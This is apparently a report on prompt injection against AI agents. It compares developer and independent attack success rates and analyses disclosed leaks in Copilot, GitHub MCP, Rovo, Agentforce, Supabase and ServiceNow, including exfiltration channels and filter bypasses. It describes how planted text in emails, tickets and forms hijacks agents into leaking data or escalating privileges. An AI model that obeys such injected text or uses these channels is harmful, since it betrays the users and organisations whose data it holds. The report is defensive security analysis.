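By late 2026 the largest developers were reporting low attack success rates in their system cards, which describe how a model was tested before release. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, summarised Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5. According to its summary, adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 0.41% with that model and 2.09% with the earlier Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts at each scenario. If those percentages refer to single attempts, a persistent attacker would succeed in a larger share of scenarios.

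Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test included. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models tested, and that it follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models did. A model can evidently become more resistant to instructions injected by third parties without becoming better at refusing harmful requests from its user.

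*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) reports OpenAI figures that show a gap between direct and indirect attacks similar to the one in the 2025 competition. The model scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection, so it failed about 0.01% of the time in the direct test and nearly 3% of the time in the indirect test. The indirect test is more relevant to an agent that reads web pages and email.

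Tests by outsiders have given much worse results. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 adversarial scenarios, and every frontier model among them failed in most of them. *INFUSE* (October 2026) covers 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, using 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. It found that a substantial fraction of the attacks compromised the agent, that agents rarely refused explicitly, and that greater capability alone did not make a model robust. Safety filters designed for chat also worked poorly against attacks hidden in an agent's environment.

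PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark measures whether attackers can steal data, deploy ransomware or manipulate systems without authorisation. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. It also says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Commercial interests may explain part of the disagreement. Developers want to sell their models, while PromptArmor and Alice, the publisher of *ENT-IPI Bench*, sell protection for AI systems. But the tests also differ so much in scenarios, attackers and definitions of failure that honest testers could easily get very different rates for the same model.

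The success rate of prompt injection can vary greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A buyer who saw only the coding result would underestimate the risk of letting the model control a desktop.

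Results from the same testing tool are not fully comparable across models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, uses 85 recorded agent sessions. Each recording stops at a point where an outsider could plausibly insert text. The model being tested continues the session from there with text generated by Shade, and the attack succeeds if the agent accomplishes the attack's objective. The report gives two reasons for caution in comparing models. A model may behave oddly when it continues a session that a different model began. Shade was also trained by attacking Claude models, so its attacks may work better on Claude than on other models, which would make the others look safer than they are.

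### Small breaches that might grow

Most of these tests assign one goal and record whether the agent reached it. This makes scoring reliable but leaves out what a real attacker might do next. If an agent marks an email as read on a stranger's instruction, the score does not show whether the stranger could also have obtained the user's passwords. In the medical scenario, the agent broke the rule and leaked the data in the same step, so that case doesn't show a small breach leading to a larger one either.

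Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. For example, false information that an attacker plants in an agent's long-term memory might affect an unrelated task weeks later. Chu was the only person who classified the papers and mostly left out company reports and talks at hacker conferences, so the survey may have missed some relevant tests.

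Newer benchmarks partly fill this gap. PromptArmor bases its scenarios on chains of steps from real attacks, and *INFUSE* uses long tasks. *INFUSE* found that attack outcomes were associated with the length of an agent's run, but presents this as a reason to do controlled experiments, because long tasks differ from short ones in many other ways.

The competitions fixed each scenario's tools and let thousands of people vary the attack text. This is a good way to find weaknesses in models, but it cannot show how much damage a narrower set of tools would have prevented. A more direct test of how permissions affect harm would keep the model and the attack text the same, vary the agent's tools, and record the worst outcome with each set.

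### Whether better training is enough

Better training may well be solving the problem. The attack success rate fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5, a fivefold improvement within one company's models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. They found only a weak and statistically insignificant relation between a model's general capability and its vulnerability (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), but much clearer differences between model families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Resistance therefore seems to depend on how a company trains its models, and companies with more vulnerable models could presumably learn from those with more resistant ones.

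Real attackers also have a harder job than the contestants did. They usually don't know what tools an agent has or what its conversation contains, and every failed message may alert the victim. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts by informed contestants might resist nearly everything an ordinary criminal sends.

Training can also prevent harm that permissions cannot. Reasonable permissions would let an email assistant mark messages as read, since users often ask for this. If an attacker tries to use the assistant to hide a deadline this way, the model's judgement may be the only safeguard.

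The Gemini comparison may overstate the newer model's advantage, because it included many attacks that contestants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none that they had developed against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. Determined attackers might reduce that advantage. Training on more injections can also leave agents easier to hijack, as it did in research that Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*. Zorz explains that a large collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. A developer who trains on such a collection would learn little about other attacks.

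The main objection is that an attacker can try again. With Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the success rate rose more than fourfold, from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain well before the 200th. Some scenarios must therefore have been much more resistant than others, so a calculation that treats attempts as independent overstates what persistence can achieve.

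In tests on 19 models with 4,700 attacks selected from the 2025 competition, a single query caused violations in 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. After ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. In the follow-up competition, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Even against Opus 4.5, roughly 60 of about 12,000 attempts (0.5%) succeeded.

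*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that models' resistance falls as the model generating the attacks gets stronger. The paper, whose strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, concludes that prompt injection "is not solved". A low attack success rate in a system card reflects only the attackers available when the developer ran the test, and attackers will improve while the model is in use.

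So training is worthwhile, and the best models are now much harder to hijack than the worst. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. Someone whose agent only suggests restaurants can probably rely on a well-trained model alone and accept an occasional bad suggestion. A clinic should not rely on the model alone if its agent's lookup tool returns any patient's record on request, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

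## Disclosed vulnerabilities that let private data out

Unlike competitions and benchmarks, where researchers choose the agent's permissions, vulnerability disclosures concern products that people already use, with permissions set by the vendor or customer. Researchers normally report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish an account after it is fixed, or after waiting a reasonable time for a fix. Four disclosures from 2025 and 2026 describe agents that could leak private data to an outsider: Microsoft 365 Copilot, an agent connected to GitHub, Atlassian's Rovo and Salesforce's Agentforce.

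### What a disclosure can establish

A disclosure with a working demonstration shows that an outsider's text could get an agent in a real product to read private data and reveal it to the outsider. A fix by the vendor is good supporting evidence, because companies rarely fix flaws they cannot reproduce.

A disclosure does not show how common such flaws are, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and nobody counts the products they tested without success. It also does not show that criminals used the flaw. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw. Its entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists exploitation as "none". CISA made the assessment three days after the flaw became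 public, so it covers only what the agency knew then. The Hacker News (2026) points out in its article on Rovo that a lack of reported attacks is not a finding that none took place.

Secondhand accounts often blur the distinction between flaws that researchers found and attacks on real victims. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims, but the "hackers" were security researchers who knew of no victims. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes flaws that Capsule Security discovered in Microsoft and Salesforce products as "exploited in practice". Counting entries like this one as attacks would overstate the number of attacks.

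The researchers behind all four disclosures work for companies that sell protection for AI systems. This affects how they present their findings, because sellers have reason to give flaws memorable names, call them critical and claim to have found them first. For example, Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability, but Zenity, a competitor, writes that its own technology chief had demonstrated a "0click compromise" of the same product in 2024. The commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and in two cases the vendor of the affected product confirmed them by fixing it.

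### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

On 11 June 2025, Aim Labs published EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Anyone who could email an employee could supply the injected text. Copilot answers questions about an employee's email, files and meetings by first retrieving material that seems relevant and adding it to the context, so a stranger's message could end up beside confidential documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could obtain any data in that context.

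These attacks sent private data out as extra text in a web address, where whoever runs the server can read it in the logs. A link sends the data only when someone clicks it, but the user's browser may request an image, and so send the data, as soon as the answer appears. Zenity traces the image technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

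Microsoft's defences included a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a filter that removes links. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral, explains that a single email from a sender with no login got past both. Copilot only had to retrieve the email, which could happen while it answered an ordinary question. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* adds that customers were vulnerable under the default settings.

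Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft and NIST rated the flaw's severity differently on CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave it 9.3, which is critical, and NIST gave it 7.5, which is high. Both judged that the attack was easy, worked remotely, needed no account or user action, and caused a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity, and it judged that the flaw gave attackers access beyond the security boundary of the flawed component. The boundary judgement alone would raise NIST's score to 8.6. The two organisations therefore differed partly on whether an agent crosses a boundary when it reads what its user may read, but does so for an attacker. The same question makes privilege escalation hard to define.

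TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' argument that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. This is close to the rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

### The same product, a year and a half later

On 3 December 2026 the same team, now part of Cato Networks, reported three more leaks from Copilot, collectively named *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). As with EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email and the employee only had to ask Copilot a work question. The new leaks differed mainly in how the data got out.

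The first leak used an image that Microsoft's own Bing service fetched, passing the data to an outside server. Underhill (2026) had described another Copilot leak in June, in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report on ReLeak, that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed at least one click. The second leak went through documents that Copilot generated. Microsoft's servers processed these files in the background and sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. The third leak came from the sandbox, an isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that such sandboxes have no network traffic in or out, but the researchers broke the isolation.

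Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the flaw in generated files on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. The sandbox flaw's CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Microsoft calls this flaw critical, although the critical range in CVSS starts at 9.0.

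Copilot had gained new abilities since EchoLeak, and two of the three leaks used them. Cato's researchers also had AI agents generate tests, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. If this automation makes new channels easier to find, vendors will have less time to find them first.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), an outsider put the injected text in an issue. The victim had connected an agent to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server, a program that lets agents use the site, and asked the agent to look at the open issues.

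heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could also read the victim's private repositories because it worked through the victim's own account. The agent copied private information into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. This included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then very recent, and Invariant Labs concludes that training alone was not enough to prevent the attack.

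In this case the data went to a public GitHub page, so the agent did not need to contact the attacker's server. A company that blocked its agents from every website except GitHub would still have been exposed.

The leak required the user to make an ordinary request and allow the agent's tool calls. Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs writes that many users choose to allow all calls. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers who check each action carefully can avoid the leak. This is true, but reading every call removes much of the convenience of using an agent.

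Invariant Labs calls its finding a "critical vulnerability" in the integration, but also writes that it is "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself". Both descriptions are defensible. Every call worked as GitHub designed it, and the user's account was allowed to make it. The leak came from the combination of calls, so GitHub could not fix it by correcting a faulty line of code. Invariant Labs recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need, and it sells a product that can limit each session to one repository.

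In August 2025, GitHub announced that its hosted MCP server now scans tool calls to public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys, and by default blocks any call that contains one (GitHub, 2025). GitHub presents this as help against prompt injection, and it should stop some of the most damaging leaks. It would probably not have stopped the one in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like a key. Users can also override the block or opt out of the protection for their account. An agent is still vulnerable if it can read strangers' issues, open private repositories and write to public ones.

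### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an AI assistant that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds a company's internal documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a data leak caused by an outside document that the user gave to Rovo. Other outside content that Rovo reads could have the same effect. Rovo could read whatever the user could open in Jira, Confluence and connected services, and it sent the data out in a request to an outside web address.

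PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News disagrees because the user has to provide the document and then ask Rovo to do something. PromptArmor's narrower claim is that nobody has to approve the step that sends the data out. PromptArmor also emphasises that data could leave from across a customer's Atlassian system, while The Hacker News limits the demonstrated risk to what one signed-in user can access. The Hacker News's description fits the evidence better, though one user may have access to a lot of data in a company that has connected many services to Rovo.

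PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again in June and July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August and noted that nobody else had reproduced the most serious part of the finding. Atlassian describes Rovo as "permission-aware" and offers customers a white paper on how it detects prompt injection. Respecting permissions would not have prevented this leak, because the user was allowed to read everything Rovo sent.

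Atlassian did fix a separate flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* describes how a single click on an attacker's link could give Rovo instructions in the victim's session and send company data to the public web. The security company Varonis reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a service that pays for such reports, and Atlassian fixed it on 8 July. Neither disclosure indicates that this fix also closed the first path.

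### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead is a form that companies put on their websites for potential customers to fill in. Each submission is stored in the company's customer database as a record called a lead. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity's researchers planted instructions through such a form without logging in to the company's system. Anyone on the internet could therefore supply the text.

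Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, later read the lead as part of its normal work. The researchers tested an agent that could read existing customers' accounts as well as leads, and they extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The instructions stayed in the database, so they could take effect again whenever the agent handled a new request about the same lead.

The data could leave in two ways. The first was through an image in the agent's answer. Salesforce's Trusted URLs filter was meant to block images and links to unapproved addresses, but it handled some addresses incorrectly. Antipov notes in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (2026) that Agentforce could tell the employee it had blocked the content when the data had already left. The second was through the messaging service Slack, which automatically visits links in messages to show a preview.

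Antipov explains that an employee had to ask Agentforce to process the lead, which is more precise than Poireault's statement that the attack needed no interaction from the victim. As with Copilot and Rovo, "zero-click" means only that the victim did not have to click on anything suspicious. People who use these assistants every day will make such requests without noticing, so the label is less of an exaggeration than it might seem.

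Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), in Japanese, gives the full timeline. It dates the confirmation of the address filter fix to 19 August, while Poireault dates the fix itself to 18 August. The researchers had also used Agentforce to post deceptive messages in Slack under the agent's name. Salesforce first made the messages show who had prompted them and then, by 21 September, made the agent ask for the user's confirmation before posting. Zenity reports that the published attack no longer works, and 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had exploited it.

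Unlike EchoLeak, this flaw has no CVE, the identifier used in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. As of August, neither Rovo flaw had one either, so a count of CVEs would have left out all three.

The filter that SalesBleed bypassed was part of the fix for an earlier leak, ForcedLeak. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that Noma Security notified Salesforce of ForcedLeak in July 2025. By 8 September, Salesforce had stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

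### Where the data left

All four products had the lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Different programs sent the data out in the final step, so a control on one program does not restrict the others.

When an agent's answer includes an outside image, the user's browser requests it. That request doesn't pass through a firewall around the agent, so the vendor has to stop the agent's answers from loading outside images. With link previews, a separate messaging service makes the request from its own servers. Files that a server processes in the background can leak while the user is away. A code sandbox and a tool for opening web pages both send requests themselves, so the vendor can restrict which addresses they contact. A public pull request can leak data without an outside connection, so the useful control is to limit where the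 agent can write.

A list of approved addresses is safe only if none of the services on it will forward a request elsewhere. In the first ReLeak attack, the user's browser sent a harmless-looking request to a Microsoft service, which passed the data on.

### Why a setting can leave a channel open

Atlassian lets organisations turn off web search in Rovo. According to PromptArmor, the leak still worked with search turned off, because another component could make outside requests. An administrator might reasonably expect the setting to block those requests too, and Atlassian's page about it does not explain whether it does.

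The setting covered only web search, but the administrator needed to control all of the assistant's access to the internet. Web search may be the most visible reason for an assistant to contact the internet, but several other tools can do so too. If software enforces a limit inside one feature, every other tool has to enforce it separately, and whoever adds a new tool has to remember to include it. A limit at the point where all requests leave the system would cover every tool, including those nobody had thought of when the vendor wrote the setting.

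Atlassian documents a similar gap in a second control, which lets administrators block Rovo for a particular app. If a site runs several apps from the Jira family, blocking it for one leaves Rovo's chat and search available as long as another still has Rovo enabled.

Salesforce's filter and Microsoft's sandbox, by contrast, were meant to cover the channel in question but had errors that researchers could exploit. An administrator can learn what a setting covers from the vendor or the documentation, but finding an error in how the vendor enforces it usually requires testing, which most customers cannot do for a service that runs on someone else's servers.

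### Which permissions would have prevented the leaks

As far as the published accounts show, the agent stayed within the victim's permissions in all four cases. The evidence is least clear for Agentforce, because Antipov says the agent had only the user's access rights, while 三村 says it had its own. Neither reports that it opened a record the employee could not. In every case, the agent accessed data that the attacker could not access and the task did not require. Limiting each agent to what its user may see would not have stopped any of the leaks.

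A tighter limit would have worked in each case, at a price.

| Case | One limit that would have prevented the leak | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No automatic loading of images in Copilot's answers | Pictures, unless they choose to load them |
| GitHub MCP | Access only to the public repository whose issues the user asked about | The ability to work across repositories without granting more access |
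| Rovo | No requests to outside addresses while organising tickets | Help from web pages during that task |
| SalesBleed | Access only to the lead the agent is processing | Comparison with other leads and existing customers |

The GitHub limit is the easiest to justify, because reading public issues requires no private data. The Agentforce limit also restricts what the agent can read. Closing one channel would not have been enough, because data could leave through either an image or a Slack preview. An agent that could read only one lead would mostly have sent back the attacker's own submission and any notes employees had added to it.

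Microsoft and Salesforce fixed their products mainly by closing channels through which data could leave, but researchers later found other ways to get data out of both. Limiting what the agent can read protects the data it can't read, whichever channel an attacker finds. This is harder for vendors than closing channels, because companies buy these assistants largely so that employees can ask about everything at once.

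## Disclosed vulnerabilities that went beyond a person's permissions

The attackers in the Copilot, GitHub, Rovo and Agentforce disclosures were outsiders. In two other disclosures from 2025, about Supabase and ServiceNow, the attackers had legitimate roles in the system, and software narrowly limited what they could do. In both, an agent with wider access did for the attacker what those limits were meant to prevent. A third flaw, also in ServiceNow, let an outsider control agents without prompt injection.

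### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase provides databases for app developers. Its customers can use row-level security, a database rule that limits each user to their own rows. On a help desk, for example, the rule lets people read only their own support tickets.

In 2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated how an agent could get a customer past this limit. Willison describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A customer submits a ticket with instructions hidden in it. A developer then asks the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, to list the latest tickets, and the agent reads them through Supabase's MCP server. The instructions lead the agent to open a private table of access tokens for other services and post the contents as a new message in the ticket, where the customer can read them.

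Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a software vendor's blog post, describes each party's permissions. The customer's role allowed them only to create their own tickets and messages. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer's agent used a credential that was exempt from row-level security and could run any query on any table.

The agent therefore far exceeded the customer's rights. It also exceeded the support worker's rights, so an agent with only the support role would have exposed no tokens when it read the same ticket. It stayed within the developer's rights, because the developer's credential covered every table. But it used more access than the task needed, since listing tickets doesn't require reading tokens or writing to the database.

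### Supabase's reply and its changes

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase denies that the MCP server bypasses row-level security, and says this security remains "fully enforced". The server may instead operate with higher privileges, as it did in this case. Supabase also wrote in September 2025 that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through the server.

General Analysis had written that the credential bypasses all row-level security. Supabase's statement about the database is also accurate, because the database applied its rules correctly and those rules exempted this credential. Even so, a customer could read a company's access tokens.

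Supabase's first changes mostly targeted the model. In July 2025, gregnr, a Supabase engineer, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company now encouraged read-only access and wrapped query results in text discouraging the model from following instructions inside them. He said the published attacks no longer worked, even on weaker models, but acknowledged that the measures were not a complete solution. He also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages. Another commenter, tptacek, disagreed that the changes could work, compared the wrapping to cleaning up a stranger's code before running it, and argued that one model context should read the tickets and another should query the database, with ordinary code enforcing rules between them.

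By September, Supabase agreed that such guardrails had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real users. Supabase conceded in the same post that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database, so those most at risk may be the least able to follow this advice.

Read-only mode is a firmer limit because the server then runs queries as a database user that cannot write. As Willison points out, this would have removed the attacker's way of getting the data back. But the agent could still have read the tokens, and another connected tool might have sent them out. Supabase recommends using read-only mode and limiting the server to a single project, but both are optional, and a developer who leaves out the project setting gives the agent access to every project in the account.

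Narrower credentials took longer to arrive. When Supabase (2025) launched a hosted version of the server that October, users had to grant an agent all permissions or none. In August 2026, Supabase (2026) began offering tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions. These did not work with the MCP server at first, but now they do. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, new tokens from its dashboard are limited by default, and each MCP tool requires a particular permission. Developers can still create a token with full access, which also covers projects they create or join later.

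The new tokens would have only partly protected against the demonstrated attack. They grant access to a project's database only as a whole, so a token that lets an agent query the tickets also lets it query a table of secrets in the same database.

### Agents that enlist other agents in ServiceNow

Companies use ServiceNow's software to run help desks and other internal services. ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, has a feature called agent discovery, which looks for another agent that can finish a job when the first one cannot.

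In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that sells security products for business software, published a test of this feature. Its researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then ran an agent that read and categorised tickets. The agent called a second agent, which could also create and change records. The contents of a ticket the low-privileged user could not read then appeared in that user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

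In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email record contents out of the system. This worked because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever started the session, even when they are reading text that someone else wrote.

Three defaults let the agents discover each other. Both language models that customers could choose supported discovery. ServiceNow grouped agents deployed to the same chat channel into one team, and it marked each agent as discoverable when a customer published it. AppOmni writes that customers often did not realise their agents had been grouped.

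ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also calls the behaviours intentional design choices. Costello largely agreed, telling The Hacker News that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as research into a risk, not as an incident.

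Each setting probably did work as ServiceNow intended, but it is hard to believe that anyone wanted the combined result, which let a user read a ticket that the access rules had closed to them. Whether the problem is called a bug or a risky configuration also matters in practice, because a vendor normally patches a bug for everyone, while each customer has to find and change risky settings themselves.

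AppOmni advised requiring a person's approval before an agent uses a tool that changes records or sends email. It also recommended dividing agents into teams by task, so that an agent that only reads tickets cannot enlist one that edits records. A successful injection could then use only the tools within the compromised agent's team. Finally, it recommended monitoring agents for actions that don't fit their task, which AppOmni's own product does.

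### ServiceNow's role masking

ServiceNow has since added a limit, called role masking, that does not depend on how customers group their agents. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that it became a required setting in the December 2025 release. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* explains that an agent without a mask inherits all the roles, or bundles of permissions, of the user who triggered it, which can be more than its job requires. An agent with a mask gets only those of the user's roles that an administrator has approved for it.

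A mask could have stopped the worst of Costello's results. An agent that manages tickets doesn't need a role that can appoint administrators, so the mask would withhold that role even when an administrator started the session. Masking would probably have done less to stop the ticket from being copied. An agent approved to read and update tickets can read one and write to another, because roles are too coarse to limit it to the ticket it is working on.

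Customers can also avoid the mask by running an agent as an "AI user", an account with its own fixed roles. Administrators with elevated access can lift the requirement for a particular agent by allowing all roles, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*.

### Impersonation without prompt injection

In October 2025 Costello found a different kind of flaw in the same platform. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record, states that the flaw could let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do.

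The cause was a failure of authentication. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow had added a connection that let outside software send messages to its agents, and every customer's installation used the same secret for it. The connection then accepted an email address as proof of the user's identity. An attacker could therefore impersonate an administrator and have an agent create a new account with full administrator rights.

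The impostor's request reached the model as the administrator's own instruction, so a model that resisted every injection would still have carried it out. A confirmation step doesn't help either if the impostor answers it.

The agent nevertheless determined how much harm the flaw could do. AppOmni judged that impersonation alone posed a fairly small risk, mainly that an attacker could send support staff misleading messages in someone else's name. But an example agent that ServiceNow shipped to every customer could create records in any table, so an attacker could use impersonation to take control of the whole system. The agent only had to be active, so customers were exposed even if they had never deployed it to a chat channel. AppOmni therefore advises companies to switch off agents they don't use and to require a second proof of identity when someone links an outside account.

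AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and a week later ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and fixed the instances it hosts. It also removed the example agent. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of exploitation before the fix.

ServiceNow rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* shows that the company classified the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That category fits an agent with more privileges than it needed but leaves out the login failure, so someone searching a vulnerability database by category for authentication flaws could miss this one.

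### Whose limit each case exceeded

Privilege escalation can mean exceeding the attacker's rights, the user's rights or the task's needs. The three cases are more alike in this respect than their descriptions suggest.

| Case | Beyond the attacker's rights? | Beyond the user's rights? | Beyond the task's needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase ticket | Yes, the customer could not open the token table | No, the developer's credential covered it | Yes, the task was to list tickets |
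| ServiceNow agent discovery | Yes, the ticket's author could not read the other ticket | No, the administrator could | Yes, the task was to categorise one ticket |
| CVE-2025-12420 | Yes, the attacker had not even logged in | No, the agent did only what the impersonated user could do | There was no legitimate task |

None of the agents exceeded the rights of the person whose authority it used, which affects whether the cases count as confused deputies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term for an agent that opens something it is allowed to open but its user is not. The assistant that tells a junior clerk the finance director's salary would qualify. The Supabase case does not, because the developer had access to the tokens. Pomerium, which compares the agent's rights with the customer's, calls the case a classic confused deputy. Its usage is closer to Hardy's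 compiler, which misused its authority for someone who lacked it, but the narrower definition identifies a problem that is simpler to fix.

### Whether passing on the user's identity would have been enough

The simpler fix is to pass the user's identity to every tool and have the tool refuse anything that user may not do. The security company Quarkslab tested this with a medical assistant it had built for the purpose. The assistant's tool for fetching records accepted any patient's number, as in the 2025 competition's medical scenario. At first, a logged-in patient could get another patient's record just by asking. Adding a rule to the system prompt stopped that request, but hidden instructions in a document still made the assistant reveal the record.

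Quarkslab's researchers then changed the tool to take the patient's identity from the login session. The attack using the same document failed, even with the original, weaker prompt. They tested an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, but the result should hold for any model because the model's output no longer determines whose record the tool fetches.

This worked because the attacker and the user were the same person. But in the Supabase and ServiceNow demonstrations, the attacker wrote the text and somebody with far more access ran the agent. ServiceNow already passed on the user's identity, so the agents ran as the administrator and could read the protected ticket. In the Supabase case, a credential with exactly the developer's rights would still have given access to the token table.

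In August, Supabase (2026) launched a product that lets a company's employees use Supabase through Claude, with each query running under the employee's existing role. An employee with read-only access therefore cannot use the agent to change data, and someone who leaves the company loses access through the agent too. But if a developer with full access asks Claude to read a customer's ticket, any instructions in the ticket still reach an agent with full access.

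Passing on the identity would not have helped with the impersonation flaw, because the identity was false. Every tool would have received the administrator's name and approved the request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes a record of who delegated authority to whom from a record of where each piece of content came from. Passing on the user's identity supplies only the first record.

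Using the author's identity as well would have blocked both demonstrations. In the thread with gregnr and tptacek, another commenter, vidarh, proposed a version of the rule that David C passes on, under which an agent's privileges drop to the author's. If the user's permissions are R_u and the authors of the texts read so far have permissions R_1 to R_n, the agent keeps only

R_u ∩ R_1 ∩ … ∩ R_n.

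The administrator's agent would have lost access to the protected ticket as soon as it read the low-privileged user's text, because that user could not open the ticket.

If an agent has read tickets from two customers who can each read only their own, it may then use only the permissions both customers share. Those permissions don't let it read either ticket, so it could not reopen the first one to check a detail or compare it with a third. vidarh's alternative was to process each item in a separate context and pass only heavily cleaned data between them, which he expected to be very hard to get right. Passing on the user's identity is therefore a simple and reliable way to stop people from using an agent to exceed their own rights, but it is much harder to stop them from using someone else's rights by writing text that person's agent will read.

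### Whether more agents mean more permissions

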